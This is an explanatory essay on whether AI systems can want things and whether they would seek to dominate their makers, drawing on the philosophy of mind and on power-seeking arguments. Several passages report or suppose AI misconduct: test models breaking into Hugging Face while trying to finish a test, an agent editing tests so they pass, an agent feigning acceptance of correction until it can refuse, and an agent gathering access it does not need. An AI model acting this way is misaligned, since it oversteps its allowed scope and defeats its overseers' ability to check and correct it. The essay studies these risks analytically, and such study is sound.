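# Would advanced AI want to dominate its makers? Machine motives and what it takes for a machine to want

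## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI would want to dominate us?

Whether advanced AI systems would want to dominate human beings is a question for the philosophy of mind and for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It combines two questions. The first is whether a machine can want anything, or whether people only talk as if it did. The second is whether a machine with wants would have a reason to take power from the people who built it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that some of the best-known AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, think AI may threaten humanity's existence, but he thinks the leading arguments that machines would seek power fall short.

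The question is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler that is now in his *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler, at least half in jest, applied Darwin's new theory to machinery and concluded that people were breeding their own successors. His machines come to dominate without wanting anything, because people find it in their interest to feed and repair them until nobody can do without them. Around 1951 Alan Turing mentioned Butler in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, and said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* described draughts programs that beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener used them to answer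 the people who had laughed at Butler because they believed that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in. He worried most about the purposes people give machines. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it.

The question became practical in 2026, when AI agents (systems that take many steps towards a goal by themselves) acted outside their permitted scope. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the breach to the models' attempts to complete the test, so anyone trying to prevent a repeat needs some view of what such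 systems are trying to achieve.

### Three meanings of domination

Some people have a dominance drive, a desire for rank or control over others for its own sake. For example, the chairman of a tennis club might have given up tennis years ago and have no opinion about the courts or the fees, but still fight every election because he likes being the one who decides. This drive is probably what most people think of when they hear the word "dominate", and it is what the machine villains in films usually have.

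Other people seek control as a means. A mother runs for the school board because the board is about to cancel her daughter's bus. If the bus were safe, she wouldn't want the seat. The seat is useful because it gives her some power, which is the ability to bring about many different outcomes, whatever one wants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the main worry about AI is control sought as a means. A system that selects actions for their contribution to a task may select ones that bring it more resources or keep it running, even though neither is a final goal. Asking whether AI will "hate humanity" is therefore a poor guide to the mechanism. But the paper says this behavior depends on the system and its constraints, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power.

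Control can also fall to someone who never sought it. In a small firm, one bookkeeper understands the spreadsheet that pays the wages, so her colleagues arrange their holidays around hers and the owner won't change banks without asking her. Butler's machines rule in this way. Wiener's best-known comparison is harder to classify. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have directed the actions of a duller Roman master. If the slave had plans of his own, that was control as a means; if the master simply relied on him, it was the bookkeeper's kind. Some official descriptions don't mention motive. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Strictly speaking, an AI wouldn't *want* this kind of domination,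 but it comes up in the same debates, often under the same word.

The three cases call for different remedies. The firm can train a second bookkeeper, and the mother will go home once the bus is safe, but the chairman will keep standing for election until his character changes. An argument against one kind of dominance can also leave another possible. Showing that machines lack a dominance drive doesn't settle whether control would be useful to them, and showing that they want nothing at all doesn't rule out Butler's scenario.

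### What a want is

Philosophers count wanting among the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a possible state of affairs. David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), takes belief and desire as the standard cases. Sam can believe that the shop is open or want it to be open. If the shop turns out to be shut, the belief was wrong, while the desire merely goes unfulfilled. Chalmers also separates dispositional attitudes, which a person keeps even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active at the moment. If a machine has a dispositional want, it might show only in a situation that nobody has tried. People explain and predict each other almost entirely in terms of such attitudes, and Chalmers expects that they will need them to understand AI systems as well.

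A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. The chairman's control over the club is a final goal, and the mother's seat on the board is an instrumental one. Her goal depends on her beliefs as well as her desires, because if she learns that the bus company decides the routes, she will lose interest in the board.

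Tarsney (2025) makes the distinction exact in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function *u*, which assigns every possible final outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, the sum of *p*(*o*) × *u*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where *p*(*o*) is the probability of *o*. Intermediate stages have no utility of their own, so each is valued at the highest expected utility the agent can still reach from it.

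Say the mother rates a future with the bus at 1 and a future without it at 0, and that the bus has a 20% chance of surviving if she stays at home and a 70% chance if she wins the seat. Winning the seat is then worth 0.7 to her and staying at home 0.2, even though her utility function, unlike the chairman's, has no term for board seats. Tarsney grants that he is making a substantive assumption about how an agent reasons from ends to means, but the assumption doesn't limit what the ends are.

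The formal picture also explains why we can sometimes predict an agent's instrumental goals from its final goals and its situation. Some theorists go further and argue for instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as survival and power, are useful for nearly all final goals.

### How developers make a present-day system

Most of the systems in dispute today are built around language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that represents its strength. Developers set up a procedure that adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process.

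In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. If it gave the fragment that did come next probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches zero. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue a recipe, a quarrel or a tyrant's speech. On the face of it, any aims that appear in such text look like those of the people and characters in the training data.

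Next, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on examples of the behaviour they want, which for a chatbot means conversations with good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that receives a high score, called reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects which outputs people prefer.

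A further round of reinforcement learning uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or computer code. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to a correct result. Because the program checks only the result, a sound solution and a trick that happens to pass earn the same reward, which is one reason people argue about what this stage teaches. This stage has also been gaining importance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra computation when models are used, and less from making models bigger.

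Last, developers can turn the model into an agent by surrounding it with software, known as scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory and control of a computer. A user states an objective in ordinary words. The model writes a plan, the scaffolding carries out a step and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Tarsney thinks language models aren't particularly agentic on their own but behave like agents inside such a loop.

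An agent's behaviour has at least two sources: the objective the user gives it and the tendencies it learned in training. Suppose a scheduling agent asks for access to the whole company's email. It may be asking because it needs to find a free hour for twelve people, or out of a habit of collecting access, which training rewarded, and the request looks the same either way.

### The chain of claims

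Anyone who predicts that AI systems will set out to dominate people, whether for its own sake or as a means, relies on four claims:

1. The system has wants.
2. Some of those wants favour control over people.
3. Training, as developers actually carry it out, produces wants of that kind.
4. The wants are strong and steady enough for the system to act on them.

Each claim builds on the ones before it, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance.

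The best-known argument for catastrophe is longer, because it also covers technology, economics and outcomes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the version that Thorstad sets out, claims that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also claims that agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones (agents with goals that their makers did not intend and would reject) that still look attractive to deploy. On his account, some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, this will grow until humanity has lost all power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Some critics doubt that the technology will be feasible by 2070, and a few deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, but neither objection concerns machine motives. Carlsmith's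 argument also doesn't require a drive to dominate, since it works even if agents seek power only as a means to other goals.

Thorstad's main objection about motives concerns how strong an AI's desire for power would be. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system might likewise find power useful but have other wants that outweigh it. He also doubts the claim about training. He accepts that training will sometimes instil the wrong goals, but sees no good reason to expect errors as large as a catastrophe would require. Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether unwanted tendencies will be hard to remove. On the claim that wants would favour control, Tarsney reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for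 nearly any goal but doesn't think that seeking power is one of them. Tarsney thinks the claim about power contains at least some truth.

The claim that the system has wants is the most basic, because the other three presuppose it. Sceptics hold that wanting requires something software lacks, perhaps a living body or consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues the opposite, on the grounds that nearly all the philosophical theories of belief and desire it surveys suggest that agents built on language models can have both. One popular theory, formulated by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, equates desiring something with being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This condition is fairly easy to meet. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed manner on the basis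 of states such as beliefs and desires. He would count an AI system as one if there were good explanatory reasons to view it that way.

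## Does a machine want something if wanting is the best explanation of what it does?

List is willing to count an AI system as an agent if doing so explains the system well. This approach belongs to an older tradition in the philosophy of mind. Its boldest form is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist therefore doesn't need to find a desire inside the system before concluding that the system has it.

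Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge explanations that appeal to wants by their accuracy, power and tractability. An explanation is powerful if it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and tractable if those predictions are easy to derive. The explanation that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, since we can't tell when the apple wants to fall except by seeing it fall. Explaining a woman's behavior by her desire for coffee has more power, because it predicts that she will buy a cup, turn down a fourth and want another tomorrow. An explanation from cell biology would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to work out whether she is about to order.

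### Why anyone would say that a machine wants something

The computer scientist John McCarthy applied this way of thinking to machines in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He argued that it is legitimate to ascribe a want to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. A legitimate ascription may not be very useful, since wants are most straightforward to ascribe to machines we understand completely, but ascribing them helps most with machines we understand badly.

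Even someone with a complete listing of a program has reasons to talk this way. The listing doesn't show the program's current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings could be a billion times too slow. McCarthy's most practical example was the time-sharing system, which divided one large computer among many users. If the system won't run a user's job, a repairer can ask whether it believes the job has just run or the user's quota is exhausted. She can check each guess with surprisingly little knowledge of the code.

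McCarthy preferred to judge a whole set of ascribed beliefs and goals at once rather than tie each want to a particular piece of behaviour, because one attitude can always suppress the effects of another. In his example, I may think you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. The set should be fairly consistent and change sensibly as information comes in, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. The set should also be economical, which rules out ascribing beliefs to stones, because we can explain everything a stone does without them.

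McCarthy's reasons, as he admitted, all concern the limits of the observer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought wants were more than a convenience for people who can't calculate fast enough. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An observer can also take the physical stance and predict from the laws of physics, or the design stance and predict from how the parts are supposed to work.

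In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in physics even though nobody could find one by taking a chair apart. He contrasts these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

Drawing on information theory, Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full copy, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. If 900 dots form alternating black and white bars, except for 20 stray dots, sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions takes only a little over 200, because each stray dot takes about 10 bits to locate. Attributing a desire to someone is a description of this kind, with the person's slips and oddities as the exceptions.

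Treating a machine as if it wants something can greatly reduce the work of predicting what it will do. Dennett imagines a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. An observer could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells through several hundred thousand steps, or could ask what White's best move is. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett similarly replied to the philosopher Robert Nozick that an alien able to calculate all the physical causes around us would still miss something real if it never saw us as having beliefs and desires.

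### A thermostat, a chess program and an agent

McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He conceded that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat, and he proposed the idea partly as a provocation. If we already know that a particular thermostat turns the heat on a degree below the setting, ascribing a goal to it doesn't help us predict what it will do. But the goal does help us describe what different thermostats have in common, because it applies both to one that bends a strip of metal and to one that reads a digital sensor.

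But the thermostat has only one way of pursuing its goal. When a stuck valve made the upstairs of McCarthy's house too hot, his household worked around it by turning off the whole system until the house cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The control system was physically capable of doing the same, but it had no way to switch methods when the usual one failed.

Attributing a want to a machine becomes useful when the machine plays chess. Suppose you leave your queen undefended in a position that has never occurred before. If you assume the program wants to checkmate you, you will expect it to take the queen, unless it has something even better, such as a forced mate. You don't need to know the code to predict this, and the same prediction applies to a rival program written in a different language. A full mechanical description would give you the exact move, but only if you carried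 out the whole calculation, which amounts to running the program.

Dennett thinks the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety per cent of a chess program's legal moves, which leaves four in a position with 40. The design stance sometimes does better. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may give up a pawn just to delay an inevitable loss until after the last move it examines, which looks senseless to someone who knows only that it wants to win. The want is also narrow, since attributing to the program a wish to win the tournament or to stay switched on wouldn't improve our predictions.

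Suppose a user asks an agent built on a language model to make a failing set of software tests pass. We can accurately describe the model as outputting likely fragments of text given its weights and the text so far, but that description barely helps us predict what the agent will do next. If we say the agent wants the tests to pass, we can predict that it will install a missing package and, if the installation fails, look for another source or write a substitute. The steps vary from run to run while the goal stays the same, and the thermostat lacked this flexibility. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation when it attributed the Hugging Face breach to its models' attempts to complete a test.

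However, wanting the *software to work* predicts nearly all the same steps. The two wants predict different steps only when the agent can pass the tests without fixing the software, perhaps by editing the tests. Until someone has seen the agent in that position, they can't tell which want to attribute to it.

### Libraries and invented names

A sceptic may say that the agent is only recycling what human programmers have written about fixing software. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has defended a general view of this sort, that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses. Lederman and Mahowald call their version bibliotechnism and begin by defending it. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare even though the photocopier intends nothing, because a causal chain links the copy to an author who meant to refer to him. This is derived intentionality, the meaning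 or purpose that a thing has only because people give it one.

The library view is compatible with language models writing new sentences. A crude program could take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name from its data. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the words and the structure come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald think language models can produce meaningful new text in roughly the same way.

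Invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person and state true facts about them under a made-up name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and if the name is new, the model had no human author's use of it to copy. Lederman and Mahowald also expect models to be able to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, in which case the things named would be new too.

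On a standard theory, which Lederman and Mahowald take from the philosopher Saul Kripke, a new name refers to something because somebody intends to use it for that thing. If the model has such an intention, this is ordinary naming. Could the intention belong to a person instead? Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people whose feedback shaped the model. But models without that training can probably do the task too.
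- The developers. But one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if the name referred in the first case alone.
- The user. But a random process could in principle have produced the same prompt.
- The reader, whom they consider the most promising candidate. But suppose a frog had evolved to croak only before wet nights, with a croak that sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, although the croak wouldn't mean anything in English.

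A critic can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anybody. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats people's dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe in which they act as if the output meant something. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a milder position, that most model output has meaning but the invented names don't. A critic could also accept that the name refers but reject the theory that naming requires an intention. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge another alternative, explaining the behaviour by internal representations that fall short of beliefs and desires. Denying that the name refers seems the most damaging reply, because the argument starts from an intuition that it does, and a reader can recognise Robespierre from the description alone.

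Lederman and Mahowald claim only to have found some evidence that models have attitudes. They reason that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should now think this more likely. Suppose you give interpretationism a 30% chance. If it is true, the invented names raise your probability that models have attitudes from 50% to 80%, and if it is false, the probability stays at 20%. Your overall probability should then rise from 29% to 38%. The evidence is for an intention to use a name in a certain way, which is very different from a wish for control.

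### Quasi-desires

We can use explanations of this kind without deciding what wanting is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that a system has a quasi-desire for something if an appropriate interpretation scheme would interpret the system as desiring that thing based on its behaviour. Quasi-beliefs work the same way. He calls this position quasi-interpretivism. An interpretationist would use the same condition to explain what desire is, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new word, so showing that real desire requires something more would not refute him.

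Chalmers thinks it plausible that language models have quasi-desires, and that these explain behavior in some of the ways desires do. If a model quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible and quasi-believes that a certain solution would help most, then, other things being equal, it will give that solution. He leaves open whether the model also has genuine desires. By his definition people have quasi-desires too, so the prefix doesn't mean "fake". He separately suggests that the entity that has a model's quasi-desires is a virtual one tied to a particular conversation. Dennett once held a similar view. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he thought some computers undeniably are intentional systems, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires.

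Quasi-desires are nearly enough for making predictions about dominance. If an agent reliably acts as though it wants control of a power station, the engineers who have to stop it face the same problem whether or not the want is genuine. The difference matters more to the question of whether stopping the agent makes it worse off.

Some critics doubt that language models meet even this standard, because their behaviour is too unstable to interpret. Chalmers replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour. A model that contradicts itself in some areas lacks the relevant quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires there, but it can still have many others.

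Lederman and Mahowald draw a similar line. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model is still useful, because it lets us predict that the model will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the model's further answers about Lu conflicted badly enough, the attribution would no longer explain anything. If its answers on every subject conflicted that badly, it would have no beliefs at all. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), ask whether model outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation, and answer only tentatively.

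Chalmers's reply is convincing within its limits, but it means that we have to establish wants separately in each area. An agent's steady behaviour when repairing software gives us little evidence about whether it has any stable quasi-desire about controlling people.

### Are wants this cheap?

The philosopher John Searle found it very funny that McCarthy credited his thermostat with beliefs. In a story reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle asks McCarthy what beliefs the thermostat has, and McCarthy answers that it has three. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* makes the objection seriously, arguing that interpretationism attributes mental states to AI systems too freely. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) makes a similar complaint about quasi-desires. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' remarks back into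 questions, would have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing.

Lederman and Mahowald point out that someone who thinks of ELIZA as a lookup table, a list of stored responses, can predict its mistakes, while someone who thinks it is curious can't. So a user who became convinced after an hour with ELIZA that it had desires would be wrong by the interpretationist's own standard.

The thermostat's goal can't be dismissed so easily. McCarthy accepted that it has one, but attributed no more to it than its behaviour warrants. Lederman and Mahowald are similarly untroubled by the idea that simple creatures have desires. They note that on many theories spiders and fish have desires, but few people fear "superintelligent sardines".

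This defence works, but it makes the question less important. If a thermostat can want something, we learn very little about what an AI system will do from knowing that it has wants. We also need to know what it wants and in how many situations those wants hold.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine meant to show that behaviour alone could never be enough to make something intelligent. Suppose programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the way the present one has, and prints the next line. Someone typing to it might take it for a thoughtful person with plans and preferences, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. The example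 works just as well against the idea that behaviour alone is enough for wanting something.

Nobody could build this machine. If the visitor has just 10 sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the list has to cover 10<sup>100</sup> conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block didn't think this mattered, because a claim about what intelligence *is* should hold in imaginary cases too.

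An interpretationist can answer that a good explanation has to work in a wide range of circumstances. This machine stops replying after an hour, when its list runs out, and we could predict that from the list but not from the wants we credit it with. But Block can always imagine a longer list, so this answer only postpones the problem. The interpretationist may then have to accept that the machine has wants for as long as the list lasts. Dennett's account of patterns seems to imply this too, because a few desires would summarise the machine's replies far more briefly than the list does. Most people will find it hard to believe that such a machine wants anything. If they are right, it matters how a system produces its behaviour, and interpretationism is at best incomplete.

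But the example doesn't show that language models lack wants. A model with a trillion weights can't store 10<sup>100</sup> replies, so it must compute most of them from something more general, which could resemble a want.

### When two interpretations fit

If a machine has a want whenever attributing that want fits its behavior well, two conflicting interpretations might both qualify. McCarthy thought this would rarely happen, and compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram. You never prove that your solution is the only one, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. He added that if rival interpretations were common, we would notice ambiguities about people we know that we couldn't resolve.

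Dennett was more willing to accept that two interpretations could be equally good. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown works hard at a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both can get rich, so there may be no reason to call either pattern an illusion. New Savanna (2015) quotes a summary of his view, which says that if two interpretations of someone's whole history did equally well, an improbable case, no deeper fact would settle which was right.

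Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the pattern is well founded, a short program can do the interpreting. Someone could interpret a thermostat's clicks as a game of chess, but the rules for translating clicks into moves would have to contain the whole game.

McCarthy's comparison is less reassuring for AI agents, because we may have little evidence of how they behave in the situations that matter most. The agent with the failing tests is a mild case, since its developers can give it a job in which editing the tests is easy and see what it does. If two interpretations predict the same behavior in every possible situation, someone who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to choose between them.

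The problem is worse when only a dangerous situation would show which of two desires an agent has. Suppose an agent has always accepted correction. It may want to be corrected, or it may want to avoid trouble until it has enough power to refuse, and its record fits both. Dennett's opponent Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. If something similar holds for machines, developers could try to tell which desire the agent has by examining its internal structures.

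## What would have to be going on inside a machine for it to want something?

Fodor's position, called representationalism, is that a system wants something only if it has an internal state that stands for that thing and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. *AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, quotes an estimate that most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism, at least about belief. Representationalists can easily explain why Block's lookup table doesn't want anything, since nothing in it stands for the things it seems to want.

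For Fodor, beliefs and desires have to be about something, so that a belief can be true or false and a desire fulfilled or unfulfilled. They also have to cause things and combine roughly as common sense expects. For example, someone who wants to stay dry and believes it is raining will tend to take an umbrella. The metal strip in a thermostat causes the heating to come on, and it arguably stands for the temperature, but it doesn't combine with anything in this way.

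### Agents with their goals written down

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some AI agents meet Fodor's conditions almost by design. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and filled with agents based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Each agent has a file in ordinary English that begins with its backstory, including its goals. As the agent moves around the town, the program adds what the agent observes to the file. The language model rates these memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

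One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all and asked what they wanted to do there, then worked their answers into its plans. The goal is a sentence in a file, so it clearly has a meaning. It affects what the agent does, and anyone who knows the goal can predict the agent's behavior much as they would predict the behavior of a person planning a party. Fodor thought that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that these agents think in English.

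But a sentence in a file has no effect until the language model reads it. A secretary may write "organise the office party" in her notebook and spend a week on it only to keep her job, without caring whether there is a party. Perhaps the agent is like the secretary, and its only want, if it has one, is to follow whatever instructions are in its file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model to the agent's cerebral cortex, so they would presumably reply that the desire belongs to the whole agent, including the file. That seems fair up to a point. We can tell that the secretary has a further goal because she would drop the party if her boss cancelled it, and a critic would need similar evidence that the agent has one.

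A representationalist could also insist that a desire must play the role that scientists find desires playing in human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that their agents might not meet this requirement, because the agents' internal workings differ so much from people's. They also note the standard objection that the requirement is chauvinistic.

Habits and compulsions also pose a problem. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on any radio he saw switched off. He was disposed to turn on radios, but it would be odd to say that doing so appealed to him. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that we could count an agent as attracted to an action only if it reached the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. By this test, the scheduling agent wants access to everyone's email if it worked out that it needs the access for its goals, but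 not if it asks out of habit, though the company would have reason to worry in both cases.

The argument from Smallville covers only goals that somebody wrote down or that the agent wrote into its own plans. Hardly anyone will give an agent the goal of controlling the town. If an agent seeks control as a means to its written goal, it may write this in English in its plan, where a supervisor can read it. If the tendency to seek control comes from the language model's training, the agent may never write it down, and we have to ask what the model itself represents.

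### What language models represent

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in a model's activations, the temporary patterns of activity in the network while it processes text. They review the main philosophical theories of representation, and their most useful example comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves. It learned to produce legal moves without seeing the rules or a board, and Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them.

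Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a separate program that takes only the model's activations as input, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A powerful enough probe might have reconstructed the board itself from traces of the move list in the activations. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations directly. When they changed the pattern for a black piece to that for a white one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. They also trained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well in those games.

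Other researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, writes rhyming verse. They found that it activates possible rhyme words before it writes the line that leads up to them. This looks more like a want than anything in the Othello model, because the activation represents a word that the model hasn't written yet and helps cause the model to write it.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report evidence that weakens the case for internal representations. Some researchers think the Othello model chooses its moves by thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones, and models that have learned that A is B often fail to work out that B is A. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representation may come in degrees and that a robot vacuum cleaner might have a little of it. They still conclude that language models have robust internal representations, and the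 experiments in which researchers changed the activations make this hard to deny. But representing something isn't enough for wanting something, since a street map represents a city and has no desires.

### Do models act on what they represent?

Nearly every theory of desire also requires a disposition to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models have one. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Mei and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour as a sign that models can use game theory. It suggests some sensitivity to the other player's position, but it doesn't obviously show a wish to do well.

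Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write code across many files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to give users what they asked for. But they point out that the user supplies the goal and that each session typically starts from a blank slate. They also point out that an agent's tendencies come from pre-training, later training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, with no clear ranking among them.

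The user's role seems the least serious of these complications, since people often come to want something because somebody asked them for it. Starting without memories is a feature of particular products, and the Smallville agents kept theirs from one day to the next. The lack of a ranking matters more, because without a stable order among an agent's goals, a small change in wording may decide which one it pursues.

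Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have desires. They offer two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to beat you and has no interest in poetry. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behaviour, with the model sometimes saying things it doesn't believe.

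Which reply is right affects the risk of domination. If every session is a separate agent, a plan to gain power has to fit into one session or pass from one agent to the next. But a single hidden goal could guide a plan across many sessions, and we couldn't rely on the model's reports to reveal it.

### A state with a job to do

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske thought that what a state represents depends on how it came about. For Millikan, the function of a state is whatever effect explains why natural selection kept states of that kind. A heart's function is to pump blood, although it also makes a thumping noise. On this approach, a desire is a state whose function is to bring about what it represents. Dretske gave a larger role to learning within a single life, in which an internal state comes to control a movement because the movement has led to reward.

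Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can supply functions too, because it keeps the weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. They don't think it matters that adjustments to weights, unlike mutations, aren't random. Their argument is about representation in general, but it seems to extend to desires. The pattern that stands for a rhyme word is a reasonable candidate for a desire, since training presumably strengthened such patterns because they led to lines that rhymed.

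*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses Williams's work on whether states of this kind amount to intentions. Williams thinks some of them plausibly have the function of bringing about what they represent, but doubts that they involve commitment. A model that has chosen "hat" as its rhyme may still have some tendency to produce "cat". Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind, and often choose a plan A that would let them switch.

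When an agent's behaviour fits two different wants, the function of its internal states can sometimes settle which one it has. The agent discussed earlier might want its tests to pass or might want the software to work. Suppose that every program that passed the tests in training also worked, but the reward depended only on the tests. If training strengthened some internal state because that state led to passing tests, then making tests pass is arguably its function.

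Philosophers have a similar debate about toads, which have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection kept this state because it helped toads catch flies. One could say that it represents either those things or food. The agent's case is a little clearer because its developers can look up what they rewarded, but they would still have to find the internal state that the reward strengthened, which is much harder.

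Making wanting depend on history has a strange consequence. If a power surge happened to write a trained model's trillion weights onto a blank disk, the new model would behave exactly like the trained one but would want nothing. Some philosophers accept conclusions like this, but an engineer would find the accidental model just as hard to control as the trained one.

### Reward, and a model that has stopped learning

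In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder starts from three facts about desires: they move us to act, we enjoy their fulfilment, and the things we want serve as rewards. He thinks only reward is essential, while action and enjoyment are normal effects of desire. Roughly, a creature desires something if representing that thing as real tends to set off an internal reward signal that drives a certain kind of learning. For example, if Ann wants to see a kingfisher and sees one by the canal, the signal goes off and she becomes a little more inclined to walk there.

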